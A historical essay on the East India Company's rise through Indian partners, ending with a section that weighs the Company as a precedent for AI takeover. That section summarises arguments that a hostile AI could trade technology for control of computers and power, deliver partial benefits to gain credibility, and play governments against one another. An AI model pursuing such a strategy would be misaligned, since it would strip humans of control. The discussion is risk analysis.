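When Shuja ud-Daula died, the Company's council held that its treaty with him had ended, so his son Asaf ud-Daula had to bargain again. The Company took Benares from him and raised the monthly charge for a brigade from 2.1 lakh rupees to 2.6 lakh. It then stationed more troops in Awadh and charged him for those too. In 1782, under pressure from Warren Hastings, he seized much of the treasure of his mother, Bahu Begam, to pay his arrears.

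According to a passage from Mill's history quoted on the book-notes website Book Excerptise, Lord Cornwallis later declared that the Company had extorted 34 lakh rupees a year from Awadh for nine years. The total was 306 lakh, or about £3.1 million at ten rupees to the pound. Cornwallis fixed the payment at 50 lakh in 1787. In 1798 his successor, Sir John Shore, deposed one nawab and installed another, Saadat Ali, who agreed to pay 76 lakh.

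Wellesley then told Saadat Ali to disband most of his own army and pay for more Company troops. The extra troops would have cost nearly £500,000 a year, far more than the nawab would save by disbanding his own. In November 1801 he instead gave up about half his state, which yielded roughly 135 lakh rupees a year in taxes.

His family kept the other half for 55 years and lent the Company at least 3 crore rupees for wars in Nepal and Burma. In 1819, with British encouragement, the nawab became a king and so no longer ranked as a servant of the Mughal emperor. Fisher's *The Imperial Coronation of 1819* is about this change.

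By 1856 the Company had no rival on Awadh's borders and did not need a friendly state there. Lord Dalhousie, the governor-general, annexed Awadh for misgovernment. The alliance had contributed to the disorder, since the king relied on the Company's troops to control his landholders and the Company decided when he could use them. Wajid Ali Shah, the last king, refused to sign a treaty giving up his throne but left for Calcutta without a fight.

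### Who gained?

Indian agents in Calcutta did very well. Nabakrishna Deb, born in 1733 to a family of modest rank, worked for the Company and became a confidant of Clive. By 1766 he had the title of maharaja, and his descendants were among the city's leading families. Krishna Kanta Nandi, who managed Hastings's private business, also founded a great landed family. The auctions that followed the Permanent Settlement let others like them buy estates.

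Land proved a safer investment than trade. Dwarkanath Tagore, who owned large estates, helped found a bank and set up a trading firm with British partners in 1834. The firm failed soon after his death in 1846, but his family kept much of its land. Bengali business in Calcutta declined over the rest of the century.

A regime friendly to merchants replaced states ruled by warlords, according to a publisher's summary of Roy's *An Economic History of Early Modern India*. This could be true even though the Jagat Seths, who had depended on one government's favour, lost nearly everything. Traders who wanted courts and safe roads could benefit from any government that provided them.

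Many allied ruling families also survived, including those of Hyderabad, Travancore and Baroda, but loyalty was a poor guide to which dynasties would last. The houses of Sindhia and Holkar survived even though they had fought the Company. The kings of Awadh lost their throne after decades of paying the Company and lending it money.

### The revolt of 1857

On 9 May 1857 the army at Meerut, north-east of Delhi, imprisoned 85 Indian cavalrymen for refusing new rifle cartridges. Soldiers believed the cartridges were greased with cow and pig fat, which would defile Hindus and Muslims. The next day their comrades freed them, killed Europeans in the town and set off for Delhi, where they persuaded the old Mughal emperor to lead them. The revolt spread across much of northern India and lasted into 1858, and longer in some places.

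People have argued about the nature of the 1857 rebellion ever since. Joshi, in *1857; or, Can the Indian 'Mutiny' Be Fixed?*, points out that it was neither Indian in any collective sense nor only a mutiny. *A madness ate into all the army* (Cambridge University Press, 2025) contrasts the British view of the rebellion as madness with that of V. D. Savarkar, who in 1908–09 called it India's first war of independence. Neither view explains why so many Indians helped the Company defeat the rebellion.

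The choices that people made often followed from what the Company had recently given them or taken away.

| Group | Position before the revolt | What most of them did |
|---|---|---|
| Sepoys of the Bengal army | Losing privileges, with few other employers | Mutinied |
| Sepoys of the Madras and Bombay armies | Recruited from other regions | Stayed in service |
| Nana Sahib, adopted son of Baji Rao II | The Company had refused him his father's pension | Led the revolt at Kanpur |
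| Lakshmibai, Rani of Jhansi | The Company had rejected her adopted son as heir and annexed the state | Joined the revolt |
| Landholders of Awadh | Had lost their king, and often some of their villages | Rebelled in large numbers |
| Rulers of Hyderabad, Gwalior and Patiala | Still on their thrones | Helped the Company |
| Landowners in Bengal | Had secure titles under the law of 1793 | Stayed loyal |

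The Bengal sepoys had the most to lose from changes in the Company's terms. Hastings had once spared them a sea voyage, but from 1856 new recruits had to agree to serve overseas. Until the Company annexed Awadh, soldiers could also use British officers to press their families' claims on the king's government. Only 12 of the Bengal army's 74 regular infantry regiments survived into the army that replaced it. Mutinies broke out in three of the Bombay army's 29 regiments.

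Rulers who stayed loyal to the Company could not always keep their soldiers loyal. Jayaji Rao Sindhia of Gwalior supported the Company, but a sepoy force that he paid for, commanded by British officers, joined the rebels. In June 1858 most of his own troops deserted too, and he fled to Agra. At Hyderabad the minister, Salar Jung, kept the Nizam's state on the Company's side when a crowd attacked the Residency. The Sikh rulers of Patiala and its neighbours guarded the road that the British used to bring troops from the Punjab to Delhi.

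Many of those troops were Sikhs and other Punjabis. The Company had conquered the Punjab only in 1849, with the help of Bengal sepoys whom many Punjabis still resented. It now offered Punjabis pay and the chance to plunder Delhi. As it had in Bengal in the 1750s, the Company raised a new army from people who had their own reasons to fight its enemies.

Bankers mostly wanted to protect their property. Roy argues in *The Mutiny and the Merchants* (2016) that this concern shaped the course of the revolt as much as landholders' interests did. The rebel government in Delhi had no regular taxes and demanded money from the city's bankers, who paid as little as they could. At Agra, the contractor Jyoti Prasad supplied the British garrison with food, although the Company had prosecuted him for fraud a few years before. Some merchants, however, worked with Nana Sahib's government at Kanpur. The rebels'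 shortage of money weakened them, but it does not show that most bankers preferred British rule, since many would have tried to avoid forced loans to any government.

Their losses only roughly explain who rebelled. The Company had annexed Nagpur in 1854, as it had Jhansi, yet Nagpur's royal family did not rebel. After the revolt, the Crown promised to recognise the princes' adopted heirs and gave land to Patiala and other allies. It also returned most of the Awadh landholders' estates, even to many who had rebelled, because it wanted their help in governing the countryside. The high-caste villagers who had filled the Bengal army fared worse. The Crown recruited far more of its soldiers in the Punjab, and families in Awadh and Bihar lost much of the military work they had relied on for generations.

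### Did the partners choose badly?

Many of the men who made the first bargains with the Company benefited from them. Muhammad Ali claimed Arcot for 46 years, Shuja ud-Daula enlarged Awadh, and a sepoy who enlisted in 1780 could retire with land or a pension. Their sons, grandsons and successors suffered the heaviest losses.

A simple calculation shows why a ruler might knowingly accept such a bargain. Suppose an alliance adds 2 to his family's yearly income for 35 years, then costs it 10 a year for ever. If he values income 3 per cent less for each year he has to wait for it, the gains are worth about 43 today and the losses about 118, so he should refuse. At 10 per cent, the gains are worth about 19 and the losses less than 4, so he should accept. The gains and losses are equal at a little over 5 per cent.

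The figures are invented, but Muhammad Ali did borrow at 10 per cent, and often at much more. At such rates, he was giving up a great deal of future income for immediate money. He may have done so out of desperation rather than indifference to his heirs, since he might have had no throne to leave them if he could not pay his protectors.

The bankers of Benares had an easier decision. Open's review of one of Roy's books quotes his view that they "feared state collapse more than British rule". A banker could move his money if the Company treated him badly, and he did not have to give up an army or a throne to do business with it. Even with hindsight, many of them seem to have chosen sensibly.

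Backing the Company hurt the Jagat Seths within their own lifetimes, but it is hard to say that they should have foreseen this. In 1757 the Company had never governed a large Indian province, and the family had kept its business intact through a change of nawab in 1740. They had good reason to think that Siraj ud-Daula was a greater danger than the Company.

In the 1750s Indian rulers and bankers had several possible protectors and little evidence of how the Company would behave. Later partners knew far more, but by then most of the other protectors had gone. By 1800 the Nizam of Hyderabad could see what had happened in Bengal, how deeply Arcot was in debt and how often the Company had raised its charges in Awadh. He signed a permanent alliance anyway. His French-trained regiments were gone, Tipu was dead, and the Marathas still claimed a share of his taxes.

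## How much of the conquest do willing partners explain?

By 1800 the Nizam of Hyderabad had few possible allies besides the Company, partly because its armies had beaten other powers he might have turned to. His alliance therefore resulted from the Company's strength as well as adding to it. Judging how much the partners contributed means comparing their help with the Company's military skill, its support from the British state, and its luck.

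### Military skill

Gordon, in *The limited adoption of European-style military forces by eighteenth century rulers*, describes a Mughal army as heavy cavalry armed with bows and swords. If its commander died or retreated, the army fled. The European infantry that fought in India in the 1750s stood in lines and fired on command. Its officers could take over from a dead commander, so a beaten unit could retreat in order.

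The best European troops could fire three rounds a minute, but their muskets reached no more than about 80 yards. A galloping horse covers that distance in roughly seven seconds, so each soldier got only one shot at a charging horseman. The troops therefore had to fire together in large numbers, and Gordon finds that units of fewer than 200 could not stop a charge. They also needed a steady supply of grain and ammunition, and in western India the Marathas defeated both a French army and a British one by cutting off their supplies.

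Indian rulers soon saw what the new infantry could do. In 1756 the Peshwa asked the Company's envoy for English troops and guns. Mir Qasim raised 25,000 infantry in Bengal, and Tipu Sultan gave his army uniforms, training manuals and medals on the European model. The Company tried to protect its lead. Its directors barred Indians, foreigners and Roman Catholics from its powder magazines. In 1765 it disbanded its Indian cavalry, afraid that the men would learn the massed charges that broke infantry in Europe.

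Few rulers copied the whole system, and Gordon thinks the reason was political. Landed families served a ruler as cavalry in return for a *watan*, a hereditary share of the taxes of their home district. A ruler who wanted to pay infantry in cash needed those taxes back, and a foot soldier fighting in line had little chance to earn a watan by individual courage. In the early 1780s a newswriter at Mahadji Sindhia's court reported that Sindhia was spending heavily on infantry while his Maratha horsemen could not clear their debts even by selling their horses. A ruler who modernised his army could lose his oldest supporters, whereas the Company had no such families to offend.

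Military skill does not seem to have decided the conquest, because the Company did worse early on, when its rivals had little trained infantry, than it did later. It beat much larger armies at Plassey and Buxar, but until 1784 it lost or drew about as often as it won. It began to win consistently in the 1790s, when Tipu and Sindhia both had modern infantry. Cooper judges that Sindhia's sepoys were often better than the Company's.

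Indian rulers never matched the Company in officers. Kaushik Roy writes in Nuova Antologia Militare that neither Mysore nor the Marathas founded a military academy, so both depended on European officers of doubtful loyalty. The Company took advantage of this in 1803 by offering pensions to Sindhia's officers. According to Gordon, English commanders had learned by then that the best way to weaken an enemy was to negotiate defections. Negotiating them was a military skill, but it worked only when someone on the other side was willing to leave.

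Gordon also argues that adopting European methods did not decide which states survived. Sindhia's state lasted and Tipu's did not, while hundreds of small states with old-fashioned cavalry continued under British supremacy. But Gordon says the small states survived because they threatened the British less, so their survival is weak evidence of how well their cavalry could fight.

### Ships, soldiers and money from Britain

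Mir Jafar and the Jagat Seths could not have bargained with Clive if the navy had not brought him to Bengal. In 1756 his army was in Madras, some 1,400 kilometres from the nawab in Calcutta. Admiral Watson's squadron carried the army to Bengal, along with a detachment of the 39th Foot, the first regiment of the king's army to serve in India. In March 1757, the guns of Watson's warships broke the defences of the French fort at Chandernagore.

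The king's troops fought in most of the later wars too. Two Highland regiments were at Assaye in 1803. George III, who also ruled Hanover, leased two Hanoverian regiments to the Company for seven years in the 1780s.

Britain also had better harbours. The Company's dockyard at Bombay could repair or even build a 74-gun warship. The nearest French base was Mauritius, which was short of naval stores and had to import food from the Cape of Good Hope. As Kaushik Roy explains, French fleets could reach India but not stay long.

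Ships were much less useful inland. In 1768 an expedition from Bombay attacked Haidar Ali's ports, and the Company captured about forty of his vessels during the war. But the next year he reached Madras with his cavalry and obtained peace on his own terms. Britain was also weaker at sea than its enemies in 1780, when it had 30 per cent of the world's naval tonnage and they had 46 per cent. Haidar asked France for 10,000 soldiers, but only about 400 served with him at first. The Company survived its most dangerous war partly because France was fighting mainly in the Atlantic.

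The British government helped the Company more with ships and men than with money. In 1767 the Company agreed to pay the government £400,000 a year in return for keeping Bengal's revenue. *Corporate Sovereign Awakening and the Making of Modern State Sovereignty* (Srivastava 2022) describes how war, corruption and the loss of its American tea trade soon left the Company unable to pay. In 1773 Parliament rescued it with £1.5 million, about as much as seven months of taxes from Bengal, Bihar and Orissa.

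The bailout may have saved the Company from bankruptcy, but it did not pay for the conquest. Roy estimates that the Company raised 90 per cent of its war finance in India, although borrowing there cost about twice as much as in England. The Company also paid for some of Britain's wars elsewhere. According to Markovits's *The Indian Economy and the British Empire in the Company Period* (2017), expeditions to Manila in 1762, Ceylon in 1795 and Java in 1811 took many Indian lives and a great deal of Indian money, and the Company gained little from them.

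### Was the Company a non-state body?

The Company had a royal charter and relied on the king's ships and soldiers. Kaushik Roy calls it an extension of the British state in Asia. Philip Stern's *The Company-State* (2011) instead treats it as a political body in its own right that collected taxes, founded colonies and made war well before the 1750s.

In the 1680s the Company's directors held that the authority of Crown and Parliament stopped at the borders of England and Wales. They told their agents to obtain Mughal grants in the Company's name rather than the English nation's, so that the Company would have jurisdiction in Asia. In 1689 they wrote to Bombay that revenue mattered as much as trade, because it would make the Company a nation in India.

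Andrew Phillips and J. C. Sharman apply the idea of a company-state to Dutch and English companies around the world. Phillips and Sharman (2020), in *Company-states and the creation of the global international system*, define company-states as hybrids, with the powers of a government and the shareholders of a business. They argue that these companies did well for several reasons:

- They had their own armed forces, which cost less than buying protection from others.
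- They had permanent capital, so one failed voyage did not ruin them.
- They let agents on the spot make decisions, since orders from Europe took months to arrive.
- The English Company let its employees trade privately, which gave them a personal stake in its success.

Private trade also had serious costs, since it drew the Company into a war with Mir Qasim that its shareholders had not asked for.

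Whether the Company was independent of the British state depends on the date. Ministers in London did not order the overthrow of Siraj ud-Daula. In 1769 the government asked the Company to give a naval commander a vote on its councils in India. The directors gave him a share only in decisions about war and peace that involved the king's forces.

Parliament then took control in stages. In 1773 it resolved that the Company's military and civil powers belonged by right to the state. The directors said they would rather refuse the bailout than accept its terms. Lord North, the prime minister, did not press the question of who owned Bengal, but the Regulating Act of that year named Warren Hastings governor-general and gave his government some authority over Madras and Bombay.

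This control was still weak. When Parliament asked for Hastings's removal in 1782, the directors agreed in August but changed their minds in October because he was doing well in the war with the Marathas. Two years later, Pitt's India Act created a board of six government commissioners to supervise the Company's political and military affairs. The directors kept control of trade and most appointments.

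Srivastava examined the records of 16,740 meetings of directors and shareholders between 1678 and 1795. She argues that the conquest of Bengal changed how the Company saw itself. In 1698 the directors had defended its "rights, privileges, and inheritances", but in 1773 they spoke only of rights. She concludes that they had come to regard sovereignty as the Company's own possession, and that this alarmed Parliament as much as the Company's misgovernment did. The timing fits her argument, but the directors were petitioning to keep a valuable business, so they may have chosen their words to persuade Parliament rather than to express what they believed.

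The Company therefore won Bengal largely under its own direction, with help from the British state. By the time Lord Wellesley fought Tipu and the Marathas, it was much closer to an arm of that state, though it still raised its own money and most of its own army. According to Welsch (2022), the army was so influential in Company India that it sometimes came close to running the state there.

In 1813 Parliament ended the Company's monopoly of trade with India and declared the Crown sovereign over its territories. The Company stopped trading in 1833 and became purely an administrator. After the revolt of 1857, the Government of India Act of 1858 gave the Company's territories and armies to the Crown, and a cabinet minister took over the work of the directors and the board. The Company was dissolved in 1874. Phillips and Sharman think company-states lost their purpose once European governments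 could fight and rule overseas themselves, while the cost of governing large populations used up the companies' profits.

### Luck

In the 1680s the Company's directors chose Bombay, not Bengal, as the main seat of their power in Asia. But by the late 1720s Bengal supplied 70 per cent of the Company's trade, so it had valuable property there when Siraj attacked. The Company was lucky that the province with the best cloth also had some of the richest farmland.

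The French at Chandernagore and the Dutch at Chinsura had settled on the same river as the Company, so being in Bengal does not by itself explain why the Company won.

The Company also benefited from events it had no part in. Rain at Plassey soaked the nawab's gunpowder. In 1761 the Afghans beat the Peshwa's army at Panipat, but they had to leave Delhi after their troops mutinied. The defeat and the withdrawal removed the Company's two strongest potential rivals in the north just as it was taking over Bengal. Haidar Ali died in 1782 in the middle of a war with the Company.

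The Company also had bad luck, including the famine of 1770. Luck could decide a battle or create an opening, but the Company had to be able to survive setbacks. It survived its defeats at Wadgaon and Conjeeveram because it still had Bengal's taxes and could raise more troops, whereas Siraj lost his throne and his life after a single defeat.

### Why did the French and the Dutch lose?

The French company is the best test of the partnership explanation because it also had Indian partners. Joseph-François Dupleix, the governor of Pondicherry from 1742, had Indian partners, including trained sepoys, before Clive did. In 1749 his troops helped Chanda Sahib, a claimant to Arcot, defeat and kill its nawab. Two years later, the French officer Bussy put Salabat Jang on the throne of Hyderabad. Salabat Jang then gave the French the taxes of the Northern Circars to pay Bussy's troops. The English were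 backing Muhammad Ali, whose hold on Arcot was precarious, so the French had the stronger partners in 1751.

The French lost these partners one after another. Chanda Sahib's enemies killed him in 1752 after the French force supporting him became trapped. The French company, worried about the cost of the wars, recalled Dupleix in 1754. In 1758 a new commander, Lally, called Bussy away from Hyderabad to attack Madras. An East India Company force from Bengal then took the French base in the Northern Circars, and Salabat Jang made terms with the English. The French fleet left for Mauritius in 1759, and Pondicherry surrendered in January 1761 after a long siege with no relief from the sea.

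Phillips and Sharman blame French failures overseas on royal control. French kings promised investors a monopoly, a say in management and security for their capital, then broke every promise. The companies were so unattractive to investors that nobles could settle fines by buying shares in them. Royal control helps explain why French companies were short of money, but Bussy had found a source of revenue in India by 1753. He lost it because he had too few troops to defend it while Lally attacked Madras.

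The Dutch had a weaker partner in Mir Jafar, who secretly encouraged them in 1759, but Clive was near enough to make him change his mind. The Dutch Republic was neutral in the war between Britain and France, so it sent no navy to help. Without help from the Royal Navy, three of the Company's armed merchant ships beat the seven Dutch vessels in the river. The Dutch company was also in decline, and for most of the century governing its territories cost more than it earned from trade.

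| Case | Indian partners | Help by sea | Secure taxes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French in the south, 1749–61 | Chanda Sahib, Salabat Jang, sepoys | Failed in 1759 | From 1753 to 1759 | Lost Pondicherry |
| Dutch in Bengal, 1759 | Mir Jafar, in secret | Seven ships, soon beaten | None in Bengal | Paid an indemnity |
| English at Wadgaon, 1779 | Raghunathrao, sepoys | Available, but of no use inland | Bengal's | Capitulated, but continued the war |
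| English in Bengal, 1756–65 | Nobles, bankers, sepoys | Watson's squadron | Three districts from 1760, the rest from 1765 | Won Bengal |

Willing partners were clearly not enough to win. The French had good partners and lost, and the English lost at Wadgaon despite their alliance with Raghunathrao. Roy's argument about revenue fits the table well, since only the English in Bengal gained tax revenue that nobody managed to take back. But four cases are too few to separate the effect of revenue from that of sea power, because the French lost both in the same year.

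P. J. Marshall, as Kaushik Roy summarises him, argues that Britain won an empire in India while losing one in North America because it found local elites to work with in India and failed to do so in America. Yet by one estimate a third of the American colonists were loyal to the king, and in 1778 Britain had committed 50,000 soldiers to the war there. It did not raise a large enough army from these loyalists, and in 1781 a French fleet cut off its southern army at Yorktown.

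Indian soldiers were necessary, however. No European company conquered a large part of India without them, and Britain could not have sent enough men to replace them. The Company's army of 1805 was three times the size of the force Britain had committed to North America in 1778. A sepoy also cost less than half as much as a European soldier, so the same money would have paid for less than half as many Europeans.

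It is harder to say that the Company needed any particular ruler, banker or noble. It replaced Mir Jafar with Mir Qasim and then brought Mir Jafar back. It won at Buxar without a conspiracy in the enemy's camp. In Bengal in 1757, it probably needed someone at court, because Clive hesitated to cross the river even with Mir Jafar's promise.

### How willing were the partners?

The historian Ronald Robinson made local partners central to the study of empire. In 1972 he asked how a handful of European officials had controlled the large and varied societies of Asia and Africa, and answered that local people collaborated with them. He argued that collaborators helped to create and sustain empires, and that empires ended when these people withdrew their support. MacDonald's later work on social ties develops a similar idea.

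Bührer, Eichmann and colleagues, in *Cooperation and Empire*, accept much of this theory but say it may be partly a truism, although most earlier historians had ignored it. They also say it divides people too neatly into colonisers and colonised and concentrates too much on elites. The word "collaborator" suggests treason to a nation, when no Indian nation yet existed. They prefer "cooperation", but warn that this word can make exploitation sound friendly, since officials often used force to get proof that local people consented to their rule.

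If every empire had collaborators, their presence cannot explain why the Company succeeded in India and the French failed. Robinson's theory is better at explaining how the Company governed so many people.

The choices a partner had also matter. The table below sorts some of the Company's partners by who was threatening them when they agreed.

| Partner | Main threat at the time | Other choices |
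|---|---|---|
| Village recruits in the 1770s | None from the Company | Farming, or another army |
| Bankers of Benares in the 1790s | None from the Company | Other borrowers |
| Mir Jafar in 1757 | Siraj ud-Daula | Loyalty, or a coup without the English |
| The Nizam in 1790 | The Marathas and Tipu | An alliance with Tipu |
| Baji Rao II in 1802 | Holkar, who had just defeated him | Accepting Holkar's control |
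| Mahadji Sindhia in 1781 | The Company, which had attacked his camp | Continuing to fight |
| Emperor Shah Alam in 1765 | The Company, which had beaten his allies | Another protector |
| Saadat Ali of Awadh in 1801 | The Company, whose troops were already in his state | Almost none |

The recruits and the bankers chose most freely. Poverty pushed some villagers to enlist, but that poverty came from the uncertain monsoon rather than from the Company. Recruits were much less free once they had joined, and Munro had some of them executed for mutiny in 1764.

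Mir Jafar, the Nizam and Baji Rao II all sought the Company's protection because they feared other Indians. Mir Jafar and the Nizam had real alternatives, but Baji Rao had already lost his capital city. All three decisions count as willing if the test is whether the Company forced them.

The rulers in the last three rows agreed under pressure from the Company or after its victories. Much of the Company's land came from agreements like these. The grant of Bengal's taxes in 1765 followed the Company's victory at Buxar, and Saadat Ali gave up half of Awadh because the Company demanded more money than he could pay. Sepoys who enlisted by choice made the Company's demands credible, and bankers who dealt with it by choice helped pay those sepoys. Willing partners therefore account for much of the Company's power to coerce, but a smaller share of the territory that rulers handed over.

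Some people served the Company willingly even though they expected it to do harm. Ghulam Husain Khan, whose family had served the Mughals and the nawabs of Bengal, offered his services to the British in the 1770s. He wrote that the Company's officials were draining Bengal of its wealth, and he was convinced they would never understand the country's customs. Bührer and colleagues would reserve the word "collaboration" for men like him, who knew what the new rulers would destroy. But the Company was then pushing the nawab's officials aside, and a man trained for government had few other employers in Bengal.

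## Is the Company a precedent for an AI gaining dominance with human help?

Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) have compared the Company with an AI system that has its own aims and bargains with human rulers and factions until it has power over all of them. They have also compared it with an AI company, run by people, that takes on the work of a government. The Company's Indian partners are the important part of the first comparison, because an AI system would need people to help it. An AI company already has staff and customers, and the main doubt is whether its own government can control it.

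### The Company as an AI system

The argument began with the Spanish and Portuguese conquests of the sixteenth century. In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, Daniel Kokotajlo (2020) disputed the claim that an AI would need more power than everyone else combined to take over the world, citing three conquerors who started with far less. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men. When he took the Aztec capital two years later, he had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 local allies. Francisco Pizarro entered the Inca empire with 168 soldiers, seized the emperor and later ruled through puppets. Afonso de Albuquerque, who usually had about a thousand Europeans with him, captured ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal and found allies in local conflicts.

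Kokotajlo thinks the conquerors' technology was better than their opponents', but not by enough to explain their success. He attributes much of it to the diplomacy and strategy they had learned from earlier conquests. They knew whom to ally with and when they could get away with breaking their word. An AI might therefore need only a modest advantage of this kind to gain dominance. He suggests imagining a conflict in which people with AI advisers defeat people without them, and the advisers end up as the real rulers.

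Spaniards made up about 1 per cent of Cortés's final army, much as white officers made up 1 or 2 per cent of the Company's army in 1805.

Some readers objected that European diseases, above all smallpox, had destroyed the American empires. Kokotajlo, who said he was no historian, first conceded that such conquests might require a period of chaos, then withdrew this after reading three books on the subject. The objection about disease doesn't apply to India, because no new epidemic helped the Company there. But his original concession fits India rather well, since the Company rose while the Mughal successor states were fighting one another.

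The emperor granted the Company the diwani eight years and two wars after Clive's victory at Plassey. One reader, who added Clive to the list of conquerors, wrote that Plassey won the Company the diwani. That mistake makes it look as if the Company gained Bengal through one clever plot.

The Company came up again in 2023 in *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's interview with Shulman, a researcher on AI risk. Shulman described the deals that an AI hostile to its makers could offer. Countries that had fallen behind might give a lot for the most advanced AI, so the AI could promise them technology in return for control of workers and computers. It could deliver some of the benefits at once to make its other promises more believable. It could also tell each government that another might accept the deal if it refused.

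Patel hoped that no government would be stupid enough to agree. Shulman thought the AI would have plenty of arguments, and cited the conquistadors. Most of the people who overthrew the Aztecs were locals with grievances, and the Spanish later subjugated these allies too. He found it plausible that human factions, each trying to look after itself, would carry out much of the subjugation of humanity. Patel added the example of India, where the Company had allied with one kingdom against another and slowly expanded.

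The Indian evidence makes Patel's hope look weak. When the Nizam of Hyderabad signed a permanent alliance with the Company in 1800, he knew how it had treated its earlier allies. However, Indian rulers saw the Company as one of several powers, and there was no Indian nation for them to betray. People might more readily see an AI as a common enemy, but this would help only if they feared it more than they feared each other.

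Patel also mentioned Lyndon Johnson, who won the support of southern conservatives for decades and then, as president, did the opposite of what they expected. Johnson hid his intentions from his backers, but in 1757 the Company's directors had no plan to rule India for their partners to discover.

An AI system might gain power gradually, without planning to, as the Company did. According to this argument, the Company started with narrow commercial aims and took on tax collection, courts and an army as its leverage grew. People might likewise bring in AI systems to manage trade, finance or transport, and later find that, without any coup, these systems had come to control much of what a society could do.

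The directors' frequent orders to avoid war support this reading. But particular people pushed the Company to expand, and they usually profited. Clive made a fortune from Plassey, and the Calcutta council went to war in 1763 to protect its members' private trade. The directors themselves wanted revenue as well as trade by the 1680s. For an AI to drift into dominance in a similar way, some person or system would probably have to gain each time it took on more work.

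### The Company as an AI company

Political scientist Allison Stanger compared AI firms with the Company in her 2025 essay *The AI Raj*, which the blog (Roughly) Daily quotes at length. ("Raj" means rule, usually British rule in India.) She argues that the Company's commercial success gradually justified new powers, and that technology firms are now taking over public functions by offering efficiency. Her main example is the Department of Government Efficiency, Elon Musk's cost-cutting office in the US government. It began in 2025 with access to federal payment systems, and within weeks its staff could alter government databases, according to reports she cites.

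The Company replaced the nawab of Bengal three times between 1757 and 1763, and by 1767 ministers in London had noticed enough to demand a share of its money. Stanger therefore overstates how gradual the shift of power in India was when she writes that few contemporaries noticed it.

She is more convincing about speed. In a passage reproduced in The Jackpot's *The AI Raj*, she points out that a congressional inquiry takes months or years, while a firm can change its software overnight. The Company's men in India had a similar advantage over London, because they could start and finish a war before an order to stop arrived.

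Stanger (2026), in *The AI stack’s architecture is a constitution. It’s being written without us*, is more concerned with people's freedom to leave an AI provider. Someone who has spent months teaching one firm's AI about their life or work cannot take that history to a competitor. She thinks a right to move it would turn users from subjects into citizens. The Nizam lost his freedom to leave his alliance with the Company by treaty in 1800, but the Company had an army in his country to enforce the treaty, whereas a customer who changes AI provider loses only time and convenience.

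William Dalrymple, the historian of the Company, argues in an August 2026 essay carried by the Chennai newspaper DT Next that the largest technology firms are acquiring the attributes of states, as the Company did. He acknowledges that they have no standing armies and have conquered no territory. He concludes that governments can still control corporations if they have the nerve. Parliament took 85 years to bring the Company under control, he says, because the Company had so much influence there. About 40 per cent of members of Parliament owned its shares.

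Some of Dalrymple's comparisons don't work. He compares Nvidia, a chip maker whose stock-market value he puts at over $5 trillion, with the yearly output of Germany. But a firm's market value is an estimate of all its future profits, and nobody can spend it on an army. The Company's power came from taxes it collected every year.

He also says that India was conquered by a private company that answered only to its shareholders, but he overlooks the government board created in 1784 to supervise it. Still, the Company conquered most of India under that board's supervision, so Parliament's control protected Britain from the Company more than it protected Indians.

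Other writers worry that governments and technology firms will become too close. The Week's *From East India Company to Big Tech* (2025) describes the technology giants as increasingly instruments of state power. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *America Doesn’t Need a New East India Company* (2026) uses Adam Smith's attack on the Company to criticise public ownership in semiconductors and AI. The Company of Lord Wellesley's time fits their picture better than it fits the picture of a firm defying its government.

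*On the Baker-Anthropic Conversation, Power Acquisition and Escape Velocity*, posted on the forum LessWrong in August 2026, asks whether an AI company could outgrow every government and become a hegemon that no rival or coalition of rivals could effectively constrain. A company would reach "escape velocity" if its power became self-sustaining before its rivals could recognise the threat, organise and respond. The post lists the Company with Genghis Khan and Napoleon among those who failed to become global hegemons. Within India, however, the Company succeeded, and after 1818 no coalition of Indian rulers could have constrained it.

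### The argument, step by step

The comparisons with an AI system and an AI company share most of an argument, which goes roughly like this:

1. A newcomer can begin with much less power than the states around it have together.
2. It can offer some of them things that they want and cannot easily get elsewhere.
3. They fear one another more than they fear the newcomer, so they accept its offers separately instead of uniting against it.
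4. It turns what they give it into power that it controls itself.
5. By the time they want to stop it, they no longer can.

If all this is true, a newcomer can become dominant largely through the efforts of people who chose to help it.

The Company's history supports the claim that a conqueror can start out weak. By Roy's estimates, it was winning the decisive wars of the 1790s with around half the combined revenue of the Indian-ruled states. So the Company did not need to outmatch all those states combined, although the revenue comparison leaves out the ships and regiments that Britain supplied.

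The Company also had things to offer rulers, sepoys and bankers, but each of them could usually find another partner, at least until the 1790s. Its offers became much better once it had Bengal's taxes, so its appeal was partly a result of its power. An AI might not need conquests to fund its offers, since it would be selling its own skill.

Indian rulers formed a coalition against the Company in 1780, so the claim that rulers will not unite is only partly right. Their fear of one another made the coalition fragile, but Warren Hastings still had to buy off some of its members. A newcomer with less money or a less capable negotiator might not have survived.

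Turning gifts into independent power was the hardest step. The Company won most of Bengal's taxes by fighting, and the French lost their Indian allies and revenue within a few years. Kokotajlo argues that he did not pick only the winners, since three such conquerors from one small region can hardly be a coincidence. But in eighteenth-century India, the French and Dutch companies also sought local partners, and only the English company became dominant.

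An AI system would face this difficulty acutely. The computers it ran on would be in some country and use that country's electricity. The host government could use this to bargain, just as a nawab could delay his payments as long as he collected the taxes himself. The Company escaped its dependence on the nawabs by taking over the tax offices. The equivalent for an AI would be to control its own computers and power supply, which is roughly what it would ask for in the deals Shulman described to Patel.

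By 1800, most of the Company's Indian allies could no longer undo their bargains with it, but the British government could still overrule the Company and eventually abolished it. An AI company is also subject to a government, but an AI system that had broken away from its makers might not be.

### A government behind the company

The Company had a royal charter and fought with the help of the king's ships and some of his regiments. Kokotajlo calls the conquistadors' campaigns examples of "non-state entities conquering states", but acknowledges that Cortés and Pizarro may have gained their first audiences because they claimed to represent a great kingdom. A government that helps a company can also give it orders, as the US government did in June 2026.

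On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary scheme for the government to examine the most advanced AI models for up to a month before release. Ten days later the Commerce Department sent a letter ordering Anthropic, a leading American AI company, to stop all foreign nationals, including those in the United States and on its own staff, from using its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the letter arrived at 5:21 pm. The company concluded that it could comply only by shutting off both models for every customer. By 10:36 pm, AP had reported the shutdown in *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026).

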